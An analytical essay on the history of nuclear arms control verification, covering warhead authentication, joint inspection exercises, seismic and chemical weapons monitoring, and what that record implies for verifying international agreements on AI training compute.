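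Inspectors could instead feed the equipment artificial pulses that imitate a detector's signal, but that would test everything except the detector. In 2012 the three scientists knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host might allow.

### Choosing one device from ten

MacArthur and colleagues suggest a way around the dispute over who inspects the device last. The two countries design the device together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random to measure the warhead and take at least one other home to examine as thoroughly as they like. The host is still the last to handle the device before the measurement, but it does not know in advance which copy the inspectors will use.

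Suppose the host supplies ten devices, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and five others to dismantle. If the host has altered one device, it has a 10 percent chance of cheating successfully, which is the chance that the inspectors use that device. Altering more devices makes the inspectors more likely to use an altered one, but also more likely to dismantle one. If the host alters three, the chance that the inspectors use one of them is 3/10. Two altered devices then remain among the other nine, and the chance that the inspectors dismantle neither is 21/126, or 1/6. The host therefore succeeds 3/10 × 1/6 = 5 percent of the time.

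| Devices altered | Host cheats successfully | Inspectors find an altered device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |

In the remaining cases, the altered devices stay among the four spares and have no effect. The host does best by altering a single device, but it is still five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If the inspectors dismantled only one device instead of five, the host could alter five of the ten and succeed about 28 percent of the time.

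All these figures depend on the assumption that dismantling a device always exposes tampering. That is reasonable for a soldered wire or an extra circuit board, but it may not be for a chip. Glaser and Jie (2020), in *Minimally Intrusive Approaches to Nuclear Warhead Verification*, note that someone can add a hidden function at any stage of a chip's design or manufacture. Researchers have demonstrated changes smaller than a single transistor, which most detection methods miss.

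Suppose inspectors could spot an altered chip only one time in five. A host could then alter all ten devices to guarantee that the one in use was altered. If the five examinations were independent, inspectors would miss the change in all of them about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). But inspectors who missed the change in one device would probably miss it in the next, so the host's chance of success could be as high as 80 percent.

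Random selection also cannot detect a mistake in the shared design. If the agreed software has a loophole, all ten devices have it, and the five that the inspectors examine will still match the drawings.

Inspectors also have to keep the randomly chosen device under watch or seal until the measurement, inside a building the host controls. MacArthur and his colleagues call this extremely difficult. They add that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities "are not well understood" even though people often invoke it.

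Their paper also sets aside the case in which one side is not committed to the treaty. This is reasonable for a study of joint equipment design, but inspectors authenticate a device mainly because the host might not be committed. A host that intends to cheat could use its say in the design to argue for complicated parts on grounds of secrecy or safety.

### An American and British rehearsal

The United States and Britain have practiced handling these problems together since 2000. A 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, so a leak during a test does no legal harm. A joint report on the first 15 years (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017) shows that trust was difficult even between close allies.

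In 2002 an American team played the role of foreign visitors at Burghfield, where Britain assembles and dismantles its warheads. At first, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust, though the teams later reached compromises. When the British visited Pantex in 2006, the staff answered from prepared scripts, and the visitors wondered whether they were talking to real employees. In an exercise at Burghfield in 2008, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore did the information barrier's job by hand.

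The largest exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. The British played Avalonia, the host, and the Americans played Tachonia, whose inspectors came to verify the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The teams spent about 18 months negotiating an agreement, equipment and detailed procedures. In November 2011 the Americans went to Burghfield for the inspection. The "warhead" was a realistic mock-up containing real fissile material and simulated explosives.

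The host took it apart inside a "room within a room", a closed area with cameras, tamper-revealing panels, seals and radiation detectors at the exits. The detectors were there to make sure nobody carried out nuclear material or swapped it for something else.

The inspectors and the host disagreed over who could question the inspectors' checks on the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes the explanation in Hauck and Russell's review. The inspectors had not expected to justify why they wanted a particular test or why they accepted one piece of equipment and not another. The host expected an equal say, partly because a badly performed check could lead inspectors to conclude wrongly that the host was violating the treaty. The host's requests for reasons "felt intrusive and controlling" to the inspectors. When the inspectors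 refused to explain, the host began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

Both sides had reasonable concerns. An inspector who explains every test in advance tells a dishonest host what to hide. But an honest host has a lot to lose from a faulty test and cannot defend itself without knowing how the inspectors reached their verdict.

The 2011 exercise also showed that a device can give misleading results even if nobody has tampered with it. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the exercise demonstrated that the minimum plutonium mass estimated by Sandia's attribute device depends crucially on assumptions about the object. The two countries measured the same mock-up again in 2013 and 2014, partly to understand the results better. Under a treaty, inspectors might blame tampering for an error caused by a bad assumption.

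Afterwards the two countries tried to address authentication earlier in the design process. At a workshop at Sandia in 2014, their specialists reviewed what had and had not worked in 2011 and focused much of their attention on developing equipment jointly. The two governments then began building a radiation detector for doorways, the Portal Monitor for Arms Control, meant to satisfy both the host's certifiers and the inspectors from the outset.

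The players in the exercise were allies with no warheads to hide from each other, so their quarrel did not come from bad faith. Two rivals would presumably find such a quarrel harder to settle. But much of the players' quarrel came from unclear expectations, and a treaty could state in advance which tests the inspectors may run without giving reasons.

### What Britain and Norway found

Britain also worked with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. From 2007 the two countries jointly designed an information barrier, and each built its own copy. Their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, calls joint design essential because the device's only output is a coloured light, so an inspector cannot see how it reached its answer.

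Because the device is modular, an inspector can ask the host to swap any component before a measurement and take the removed one away to study. After a measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the one that processed the data, because it holds the secrets. That is also the module a host would be most likely to tamper with.

The two countries tested both copies in June 2009, during a mock dismantlement in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector, and used a cobalt-60 source in place of the plutonium. The devices worked, but the host supplied all the equipment for the dismantlement area, and the inspectors did not authenticate any of it during the exercise.

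In December 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a site belonging to Britain's weapons laboratory. This time the organisers had told the British hosts to put security first and to help only when asked. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, the hosts would not describe how they had built the warhead container or provide plans of the building. The inspectors could not judge how well their seals and detector would work, so they wondered whether the host could "spoof" the reading. They left without a suitable inspection plan.

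Even a perfectly trustworthy device would not have been enough, because the host could have fooled it with something hidden in the container or the room. The two governments concluded that a helpful host makes inspections much easier, but that only clear procedures agreed beforehand protect either side if the other becomes less helpful.

They continued to improve the device, testing it in 2012 on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland and in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. By 2015 it could confirm weapon-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they still had to work out how to interpret its results for an unknown object in a working facility. At a workshop in London in December 2011, participants from 12 other countries without nuclear weapons, and from the United States, had agreed that verification equipment and procedures still needed "major development"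 before all parties could trust them.

### Is Russia averse to instruments?

The evidence that Russia dislikes verification technology comes mainly from three or four of the people GAO interviewed. The two former treaty officials among them were probably well informed, but GAO gives no examples.

The two countries have cooperated on some measurements and disagreed about others. The Soviet Union accepted American neutron detectors at its missile bases under the INF Treaty, and Russian specialists later took part in mock inspections with information barriers. Russian weapon scientists at Sarov also built a device for measuring attributes of plutonium, known as AVNG, with help from American laboratories. MacArthur and colleagues describe it as a partial demonstration of joint development. But the two sides quarrelled in 1990 over the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, and Russia refused measurements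 meant to show where the plutonium at Mayak had come from.

Russia seems to have objected mostly to instruments that might reveal a weapon's design or that would operate only on Russian territory, rather than to technology in general. American officials also worry about revealing weapon designs. Distrust of equipment might well have caused trouble if the talks of 1995 or 2020 had got as far as choosing a device.

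Laboratory representatives told GAO that joint work between American and Russian laboratories had helped reduce Russia's reluctance, and one study GAO reviewed reached the same conclusion. Nearly all of that work has ended. The United States cut back contacts after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and in October 2016 Russia suspended a 2013 agreement on joint nuclear research. The same study concluded that Russia was now less likely to accept new verification technology in the near future.

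This seems right, although about two decades of cooperation did not lead to a treaty that provided for measuring warheads. The loss of cooperation matters most for equipment, because the American, British and Norwegian specialists all recommend designing it jointly. Engineers who cannot meet can hardly design a device together, and a government given a finished foreign device has to search it for tricks.

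### Simpler and older electronics

A simple device is easier to check, whether or not the two sides cooperate. MacArthur and his colleagues point out that the host and the inspector want many of the same things from a design, such as few functions, parts that both can inspect, and complete documentation. Neither wants a "black box" that only the other understands. Sandia used basic card computers and offered inspectors all the source code. The British and Norwegian device uses standard commercial parts.

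With an open design, inspectors know what should be inside the device, but they still have to confirm that the one in front of them matches it. This is very hard with modern processors, which have billions of transistors. To get around this, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton built a prototype template device around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. The makers of surviving chips from the 1970s and 1980s also had no reason to expect that they would be used to measure warheads.

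A government could still manufacture counterfeit old chips. Inspectors would have to destroy chips to examine them, so they would still depend on random selection. But the examination would be far more likely to find an alteration, and the calculation with ten devices would be closer to the truth. No one has published a test of the Princeton device on a real warhead. The zero-knowledge methods described earlier reduce the need for trusted electronics in a different way, but they too remain untested on warheads.

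Inspectors could also rely less on measurement. Glaser and Jie suggest that if a host can show where a warhead came from, inspectors may not need a device to authenticate it. For example, they could watch it come off a missile and track it in a sealed container. This would not help with warheads already in storage when the treaty began, and inspectors would depend on the seals for much of the assurance that a detector would otherwise provide.

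### Checking that warheads are absent

Inspectors can avoid most of the problem of relying on equipment the host supplies by measuring only objects that the host says are not warheads. An empty container has no secret radiation spectrum, so inspectors can see the actual reading and the host has little reason to keep the detector. Under a single limit on all warheads, such checks could be enough, since a host gains little by declaring fake warheads.

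Glaser and Jie point out that if a host has counted dummies as warheads and later presents one for dismantlement, the host may appear to have removed a real warhead. Inspectors might then need a way to confirm that the object had been a dummy all along.

Shielding is a more serious problem. The National Nuclear Security Administration notes that the lack of a signal cannot prove nuclear material is absent, though it can provide considerable confidence. Inspectors could use a neutron source to look for shielding, but only if the host allowed it. In a bunker, radiation from nearby declared warheads could also drown out a weak signal from a hidden one.

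New START's neutron measurements were absence checks, so both countries had accepted the principle for objects on missiles. Exercises have tried absence checks in other settings. In the British and Norwegian exercise of 2009, inspectors swept the dismantlement area with hand-held gamma-ray and neutron monitors before work began and again at the end. In between, they monitored everyone and everything that went in or out, except the sealed containers declared to hold the weapon or its parts. Using both kinds of monitor made it harder to hide diverted material, but the sweeps took a lot of time. The host supplied the monitors here too, although absence checks do not require the host's equipment.

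The American laboratories also rehearsed this approach in their 2021 exercise with baseline equipment. In March 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research ran a field experiment at a Swiss military site near Menzingen, where participants practised confirming that a storage site contained no nuclear weapons.

There is no public record of Americans and Russians trying such checks together in a working warhead bunker. A trial there would have to establish how much the background radiation interferes, how long it takes to check hundreds of containers, and whether the host will let inspectors look for shielding. Even a successful trial would not help inspectors find a bunker that the host had left off its list.

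## When states have accepted new inspection methods

Inspectors who searched a working bunker for warheads would also see its guards, alarms and access roads, which would help anyone planning to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between inspection and security is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons. According to Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, governments have made about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

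### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would usually be better off with a similar balance of power at a lower cost. Fear that the other side will cheat is the common explanation for why they don't agree to this, but Coe and Vaynman consider it incomplete, because a government can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like. They try to explain why governments refuse to do that.

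In a model of weapons inspections, one state (the host) might build new weapons and the other might inspect it. The inspecting state can attack, start an arms race or offer the host better terms for not building. The host decides whether to let inspectors in and whether to build in secret.

Suppose two states have 100 units of value to divide. An arms race would use up 10, leaving the inspecting state with 60 and the host with 30. A deal would save those 10, and if the host gets them all as a reward for complying, it has 40. The host could instead spend 1 unit on a secret weapon, with a 10 percent chance of success. Success would raise its share to 80. If the attempt fails, the host drops back to 30 if inspectors notice and keeps its 40 if they don't.

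If inspectors have just enough access to notice one failed attempt in three, the host's expected value from cheating is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × (⅓ × 30 + ⅔ × 40) − 1 = 40, the same as from complying. With less access, the host does better by cheating.

A treaty might, to be safe, give inspectors an even chance of detecting a violation, but their visits could also reveal where to strike. If this raises what the inspecting state could get by attacking from 60 units to 70, it will keep the deal only if the deal gives it at least 70. The host could expel the inspectors and start building, which is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 − 1 = 34, so it needs at least 34 from the deal. Together the two states would need 104 units, but only 100 are available. If the visits revealed less and the inspecting state could get only 62 by attacking, they would need 96, and a deal would be possible.

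A deal needs enough access to deter the host from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. If visits revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could have as much access as they needed. The two states can also avoid the problem if satellites and spies provide enough information without visits.

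The model also suggests that limits should be harder to agree on when inspectors need more access, as they do when a weapon is small, quick to build or easy to mistake for something civilian. Agreement should also be harder when the host keeps other secrets at the inspected sites, because visits could expose them. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material, which takes place in a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could happen at many military bases. They expect the ban on production to be much easier to agree on.

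### The evidence and the main criticism

Iraq is the clearest of the historical cases. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. The office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

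Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty thought inspectors "clearly unnecessary". Limits on aircraft or soldiers would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover its shortage of supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

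In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round, the two sides settled on narrower methods, including permanent monitoring of one missile plant in each country. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders had also concluded by then that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own bureaucracy and incompetence. How dangerous an inspection looks therefore depends partly on who is in charge. Vaynman develops this point in a later book, arguing that political upheaval makes a rival less predictable and can persuade a suspicious government to risk a deal, provided the deal includes strict monitoring.

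Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases they studied are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

The main criticism is that the details of inspection matter only once governments want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that the United States, Russia and China currently don't want one enough. None of them has had a recent scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and each worries that seeming eager will encourage the others to demand political concessions. Russia's refusal to allow monitors during the proposed 2020 freeze could have been meant to avoid seeming eager as well as to protect its secrets.

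Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely. Coe and Vaynman answer that a government seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through a deal. That is true, but the other side would have to accept inferiority. In the 1990s the United States wanted figures on Russia's nonstrategic warheads while keeping its own reserve, and Russia had little reason to agree, however safe the inspections were.

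### Warhead storage sites

Stored warheads are small and easy to move, so by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning a limit on them would need inspectors. How much the inspectors would reveal depends on what the host has to declare. The National Academies describe four levels of detail:

1. the total number of warheads
2. the number of each type and its status, such as deployed, in reserve or awaiting dismantlement
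3. the number at each site, with maps showing the bunkers
4. the serial number and location of every warhead

Inspectors cannot check anything on the ground without the third level of declaration, which is also the first level that would help an attacker. But the Academies thought it reasonable to assume that the United States and Russia had already identified each other's nuclear weapon sites. Visits to known bunkers would therefore reveal less than one might expect, though inspectors would still learn about guards and alarms. China would have more to lose because its arsenal is smaller and it has disclosed much less about it.

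Much of the research has gone into protecting design secrets, but the commander of a storage site might worry more about inspectors seeing the building and learning how many warheads it holds. Information barriers would not hide the bunker or its guards from inspectors.

The model explains the 1995 talks less well. Russia refused even to discuss a draft agreement that called for stockpile totals, although a total does not reveal where to strike. Perhaps some Russian forces were weak and Moscow did not want to reveal which. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) also warned that openness can sometimes undermine deterrence, for example by setting off an arms build-up. The model can treat such concerns as security risks, but if it does so for every secret a government wants to keep, it can explain any refusal and becomes very hard to test.

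### Hidden warheads at high and low numbers

Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on a ban would change the balance of power more. The same reasoning helps explain why governments cared so little about checking stockpiles of several thousand weapons.

Suppose Russia declares 4,600 warheads, about as many as US Strategic Command thinks it has now, and hides another 460. The hidden warheads add 10 percent to the declared total. If Russia declared 500 and hid 460, the hidden warheads would add 92 percent, and Russia would have nearly twice as many warheads as a rival that honestly declared 500.

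| Declared warheads | What 460 hidden warheads would add | Hidden warheads needed to add 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,600 | 10% | 460 |
| 1,000 | 46% | 100 |
| 500 | 92% | 50 |
| 100 | 460% | 10 |

The last column shows how much harder the inspectors' job becomes. To rule out a 10 percent advantage at 4,600 warheads, they would have to be able to detect a hidden group of 460. At 500 warheads, they would have to detect a group of 50.

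Each disclosure also becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink, because a single bunker may then hold a large share of the warheads. Weisiger expects monitoring to be harder to combine with security when forces are small. Deep cuts could make warhead inspections more desirable but no easier to accept.

Some people object that stored warheads already matter, because crews can load them onto missiles and bombers. The National Academies separate "active" warheads, which are ready for use, from "inactive" ones, which lack tritium and other parts that wear out. Adding 460 active warheads to the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allows would be an increase of 30 percent.

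This is a good reason to limit the reserves that both countries openly keep, but a weaker reason to search for hidden warheads. New START did not limit stored warheads, so a government preparing for a rapid build-up did not need to hide any. It also needed room on missiles and bombers, which the treaty did count. Hidden warheads would matter more once a treaty limited the whole stockpile.

### Seismic monitoring and the 1996 test ban

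Seismic monitoring is one case in which years of research did end up in a treaty. Underground nuclear explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the earth that distant instruments can record, and scientists have to tell the two apart. American and Soviet experts began arguing about this in Geneva in 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, by Richards and Zavales, says that the most important technical issues were all apparent by 1963. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Mayhew and colleagues explain that Washington and Moscow had been unable to agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need. Moscow regarded compulsory visits as a cover for spying.

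Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, asked for the later work. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes Sweden's proposal for an expert group as an attempt to make at least partial progress while the superpowers disagreed. Sweden submitted its papers in March 1976, according to Console, in *The GSE Story*, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts that July. Console also describes an earlier study, from 1969, of a hypothetical worldwide network of 50 to 100 high-quality stations.

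The group consisted mostly of seismologists and worked for 20 years. It was still reporting to diplomats when it finished its thirty-second session in August 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). It designed a system for sharing recordings between countries, tested it in 1984 and 1991, and began a full-scale test in January 1995. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for seismic monitoring being better developed than the other methods planned for the test ban, which detect radioactive particles and sound waves in the air and sea.

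Seismic monitoring put few secrets at risk, because a station can be thousands of kilometres from the test site. For most of those 20 years the main obstacle was political. Jimmy Carter wanted a complete test ban, but Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush did not. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, but Reagan refused.

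*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how quickly the position changed after the Cold War. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing in October 1991, and France stopped testing the following April. In September 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium and voted to end American tests after 1996 unless another country was still testing. Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994 and produced a treaty in 1996. The seismologists did not cause this change, but they had spent years testing a working trial network that diplomats could build on.

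### Measuring the size of an explosion

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, officially because it could not measure the size of Soviet explosions accurately enough.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield by first calculating its magnitude from the height of the seismic waves at many stations. They then convert the magnitude into kilotons with the formula magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction, where A and B come from past explosions of known size. The correction is necessary because some rock transmits waves better than other rock. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens them, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates the yield of explosions elsewhere. In 1965 it gave 300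 kilotons for an American explosion in Alaska whose announced yield was 80. An error of the same size would make a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 560.

The US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Van der Vink and Paine reply that, with the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but by no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal.

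The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments calculate the yield from the speed of the crushing. This avoids the uncertainty about distant rock, but foreign specialists have to place equipment close to a weapon before a test.

In 1987, at the request of both governments, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. At a summit that December, the two governments agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site. A White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) announced the first, in Nevada, on 17 August 1988. Preparations for it had taken eight months. The second took place at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan,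 on 14 September.

Fuller calls the experiment the first demonstration of a technological information barrier to protect secrets such as details of the weapon's design. The two governments had therefore tried out a barrier together on real nuclear devices about a decade before the Mayak prototype, although they used it to measure an explosion, not to recognise a warhead.

On the day of the Soviet explosion, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Specialists can hardly have finished analysing that explosion by then, so the administration had probably already made up its mind. The two governments agreed on a new verification protocol in 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The treaty took effect in December, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits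 to the success of the experiments.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the problems with seismic measurement to delay further limits. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group opposed to testing, so neither was neutral. But the history of the 150-kiloton limit supports them. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The Secretary of Defense then insisted on at least 150. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any of these limits, so the choice probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with verification.

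Both countries also said they had observed the limit since 1976, when each could check the other's compliance only from a distance. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they already had a workable deal without inspectors. The joint experiment made ratification possible by removing an objection, but the limit had not depended on the experiment.

### Practice inspections for the chemical weapons ban

Inspectors enforcing a ban on chemical weapons have to visit ordinary factories, because many of the ingredients have civilian uses. They may also need to enter military bases at short notice. In 1984 the United States proposed compulsory inspections of government sites, although its agencies disagreed. The Pentagon's civilian leadership wanted unimpeded access, while the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies did not want to open sensitive sites unrelated to chemical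 weapons.

The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in principle in August 1987. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva then encouraged governments to practise inspections on their own territory and report what they learned. From 1988, several countries ran trial inspections at chemical plants, and Britain also practised at its military sites. The negotiators completed the convention in September 1992.

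Companies worried about trade secrets, and governments worried about unrelated military work. The main answer was managed access, a set of rules that lets the host cover equipment, put away papers and switch off computers before inspectors enter a sensitive room. The host can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and it can restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a listed substance. This limit on analysis works much like an information barrier. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

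The practice inspections helped show that a host could protect itself this way, but political decisions mattered at least as much. In May 1991 President Bush promised that the United States would destroy all its chemical weapons once the treaty took effect, dropping an earlier plan to keep a small stock. Countries giving up these weapons completely had little reason to protect the designs. The United States and Russia, however, intend to keep most of their nuclear warheads, so a leaked design could affect weapons still in service.

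The convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another. This is the most intrusive part of the treaty, and no member used it in the first 25 years.

### How much the comparison can explain

| Method | Practical work and result | Main secrets at risk | What the treaty banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic monitoring | 1976–1996, treaty signed | Very few | All nuclear explosions |
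| Yield measurement | 1987–1990, treaty in force | Design of the tested device | Underground tests above 150 kilotons |
| Chemical inspections | 1988–1992, treaty text agreed | Other military work, trade secrets | All chemical weapons |
| Warhead authentication | Since 1967, no treaty | Designs of weapons still in service | No treaty yet |

In the three successful cases, the researchers reported to diplomats who could use their results. The American and Russian laboratories that studied warheads after 1995 had no negotiation to report to. Mayhew and colleagues expect a new United Nations expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament to start work in 2027. The group could give researchers a way to report to diplomats, as the seismologists had. It might still wait many years for governments to want a treaty, as the seismologists did.

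The comparison also suggests that poor relations alone do not explain why warhead verification never entered a treaty. Negotiators finished all three sets of rules between 1990 and 1996, and the talks on warhead transparency collapsed in the middle of that period. Washington and Moscow were evidently able to agree on new inspection methods, but not on opening their warhead stockpiles.

Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. The chemical and test ban talks involved many countries without the weapons in question, and these countries kept pressing for a treaty. The seismologists' task was easier than recognising a warhead. All three successes came during or just after the upheaval in the Soviet Union. This timing fits Vaynman's argument but makes it hard to separate the effect of the research from that of the politics.

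Research and trial inspections have not always been enough to win acceptance. Governments also held trial visits for biological weapons inspections and spent years negotiating a protocol in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its own biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

Even the 1996 test ban is an incomplete success. Mayhew and colleagues report that it had still not entered into force in April 2026. Much of the monitoring network is running, but the on-site inspections that Washington and Moscow argued about more than 60 years ago cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

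## What the record implies for research on verifying AI agreements

Since about 2023 a small number of researchers have studied how one government could check whether another is keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might bar developers from training models above a certain size, or require them to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. No government has signed one yet. The researchers are in much the same position as the American and Russian weapons laboratories after 1995, which designed ways to track warheads for a treaty that nobody was negotiating.

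### An early reading of nuclear history

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was one of the first attempts to apply the nuclear record to AI. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. He considered rules on training large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips, and assumed that the chips would have built-in features to help inspectors, such as a log that shows signs of tampering. He expressed "qualified optimism", arguing that with two preparations the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already overcome. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend once they had the political will.

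His best evidence for starting small comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspections began with research reactors and spread during the 1960s to all the nuclear facilities a state declared. The inspections were not designed to find secret facilities, and Iraq ran a weapons programme in buildings next to sites that inspectors visited. After this came to light in 1991, the agency found that its existing agreements allowed it to take environmental samples, and began taking them. New powers took years longer because each state had to ratify them.

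Baker's argument is weakest in how he decides that a problem is manageable. He asks whether some nuclear inspection system faced a similar or worse problem, won acceptance and worked. That test leaves out everything governments refused, including stockpile declarations, monitors at warhead plants and warhead authentication. He cites the covers on New START's reentry vehicles as evidence that inspectors can work close to secrets without seeing them. This is true when inspectors only need to count objects, but finding out what a training run produced requires learning something about the protected object itself, and no treaty has let inspectors do that with a warhead.

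### What the newer methods would check

Two surveys from 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and *Governing dual-use technologies*, still listed most of the technical development as future work. In 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on 18 interviews with experts to set out a much more detailed scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

The scheme requires two checks. Inspectors first have to verify what a developer declares, for instance that a model came from the training run described and that its safety test results are genuine. They then have to verify that the developer is not doing undeclared work in a known data centre or running a hidden one. A host that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker. The scheme covers only work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months.

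Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
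| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much work the chips did | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

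Suppose a developer declares a training run on 100,000 chips and keeps records of each stage. Inspectors could choose 20 stages at random and rerun them on computers that both sides trust. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the stages, the inspectors would have an 88 percent chance of picking at least one false stage (1 − 0.9²⁰). They might still miss it, because a developer could design data that makes a false stage look genuine when rerun. Detecting such data is one of the open problems on the researchers' list.

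The inspectors would then compare the declared work with the power readings. If the declared work accounted for all but 3 percent of the computing, the rest might be measurement error, or it might be 3,000 chips working on something else for months, which counts as large-scale. The instruments would therefore have to be accurate to within 1 or 2 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking only work on hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical, which would make the measurement easier but allow more undeclared work.

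A hidden data centre is easier to find than a hidden warhead, but perhaps by less than we might hope. A high-end chip and its cooling use more than a kilowatt, so 3,000 of them would draw a few megawatts, about as much as a few thousand homes or some factories. A site with 100,000 chips would be much easier to spot.

The researchers say the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The other three "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" on the remaining technical problems, and as of July 2025 many of the devices had not been built or properly tested.

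*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This fairly describes the difficulty of judging a model's behaviour, but inspectors can count chips and measure power. They could also confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test, without knowing whether the test measured the right danger.

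*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a limit on the amount of computing used in training, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. START I similarly counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Its negotiators limited what they could count as a proxy for what worried them. If AI negotiators do the same, methods for counting chips and measuring computing will probably come into use well before methods for examining a model. But the limit on computing would need regular updating, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing.

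### What governments had asked for by December 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports.

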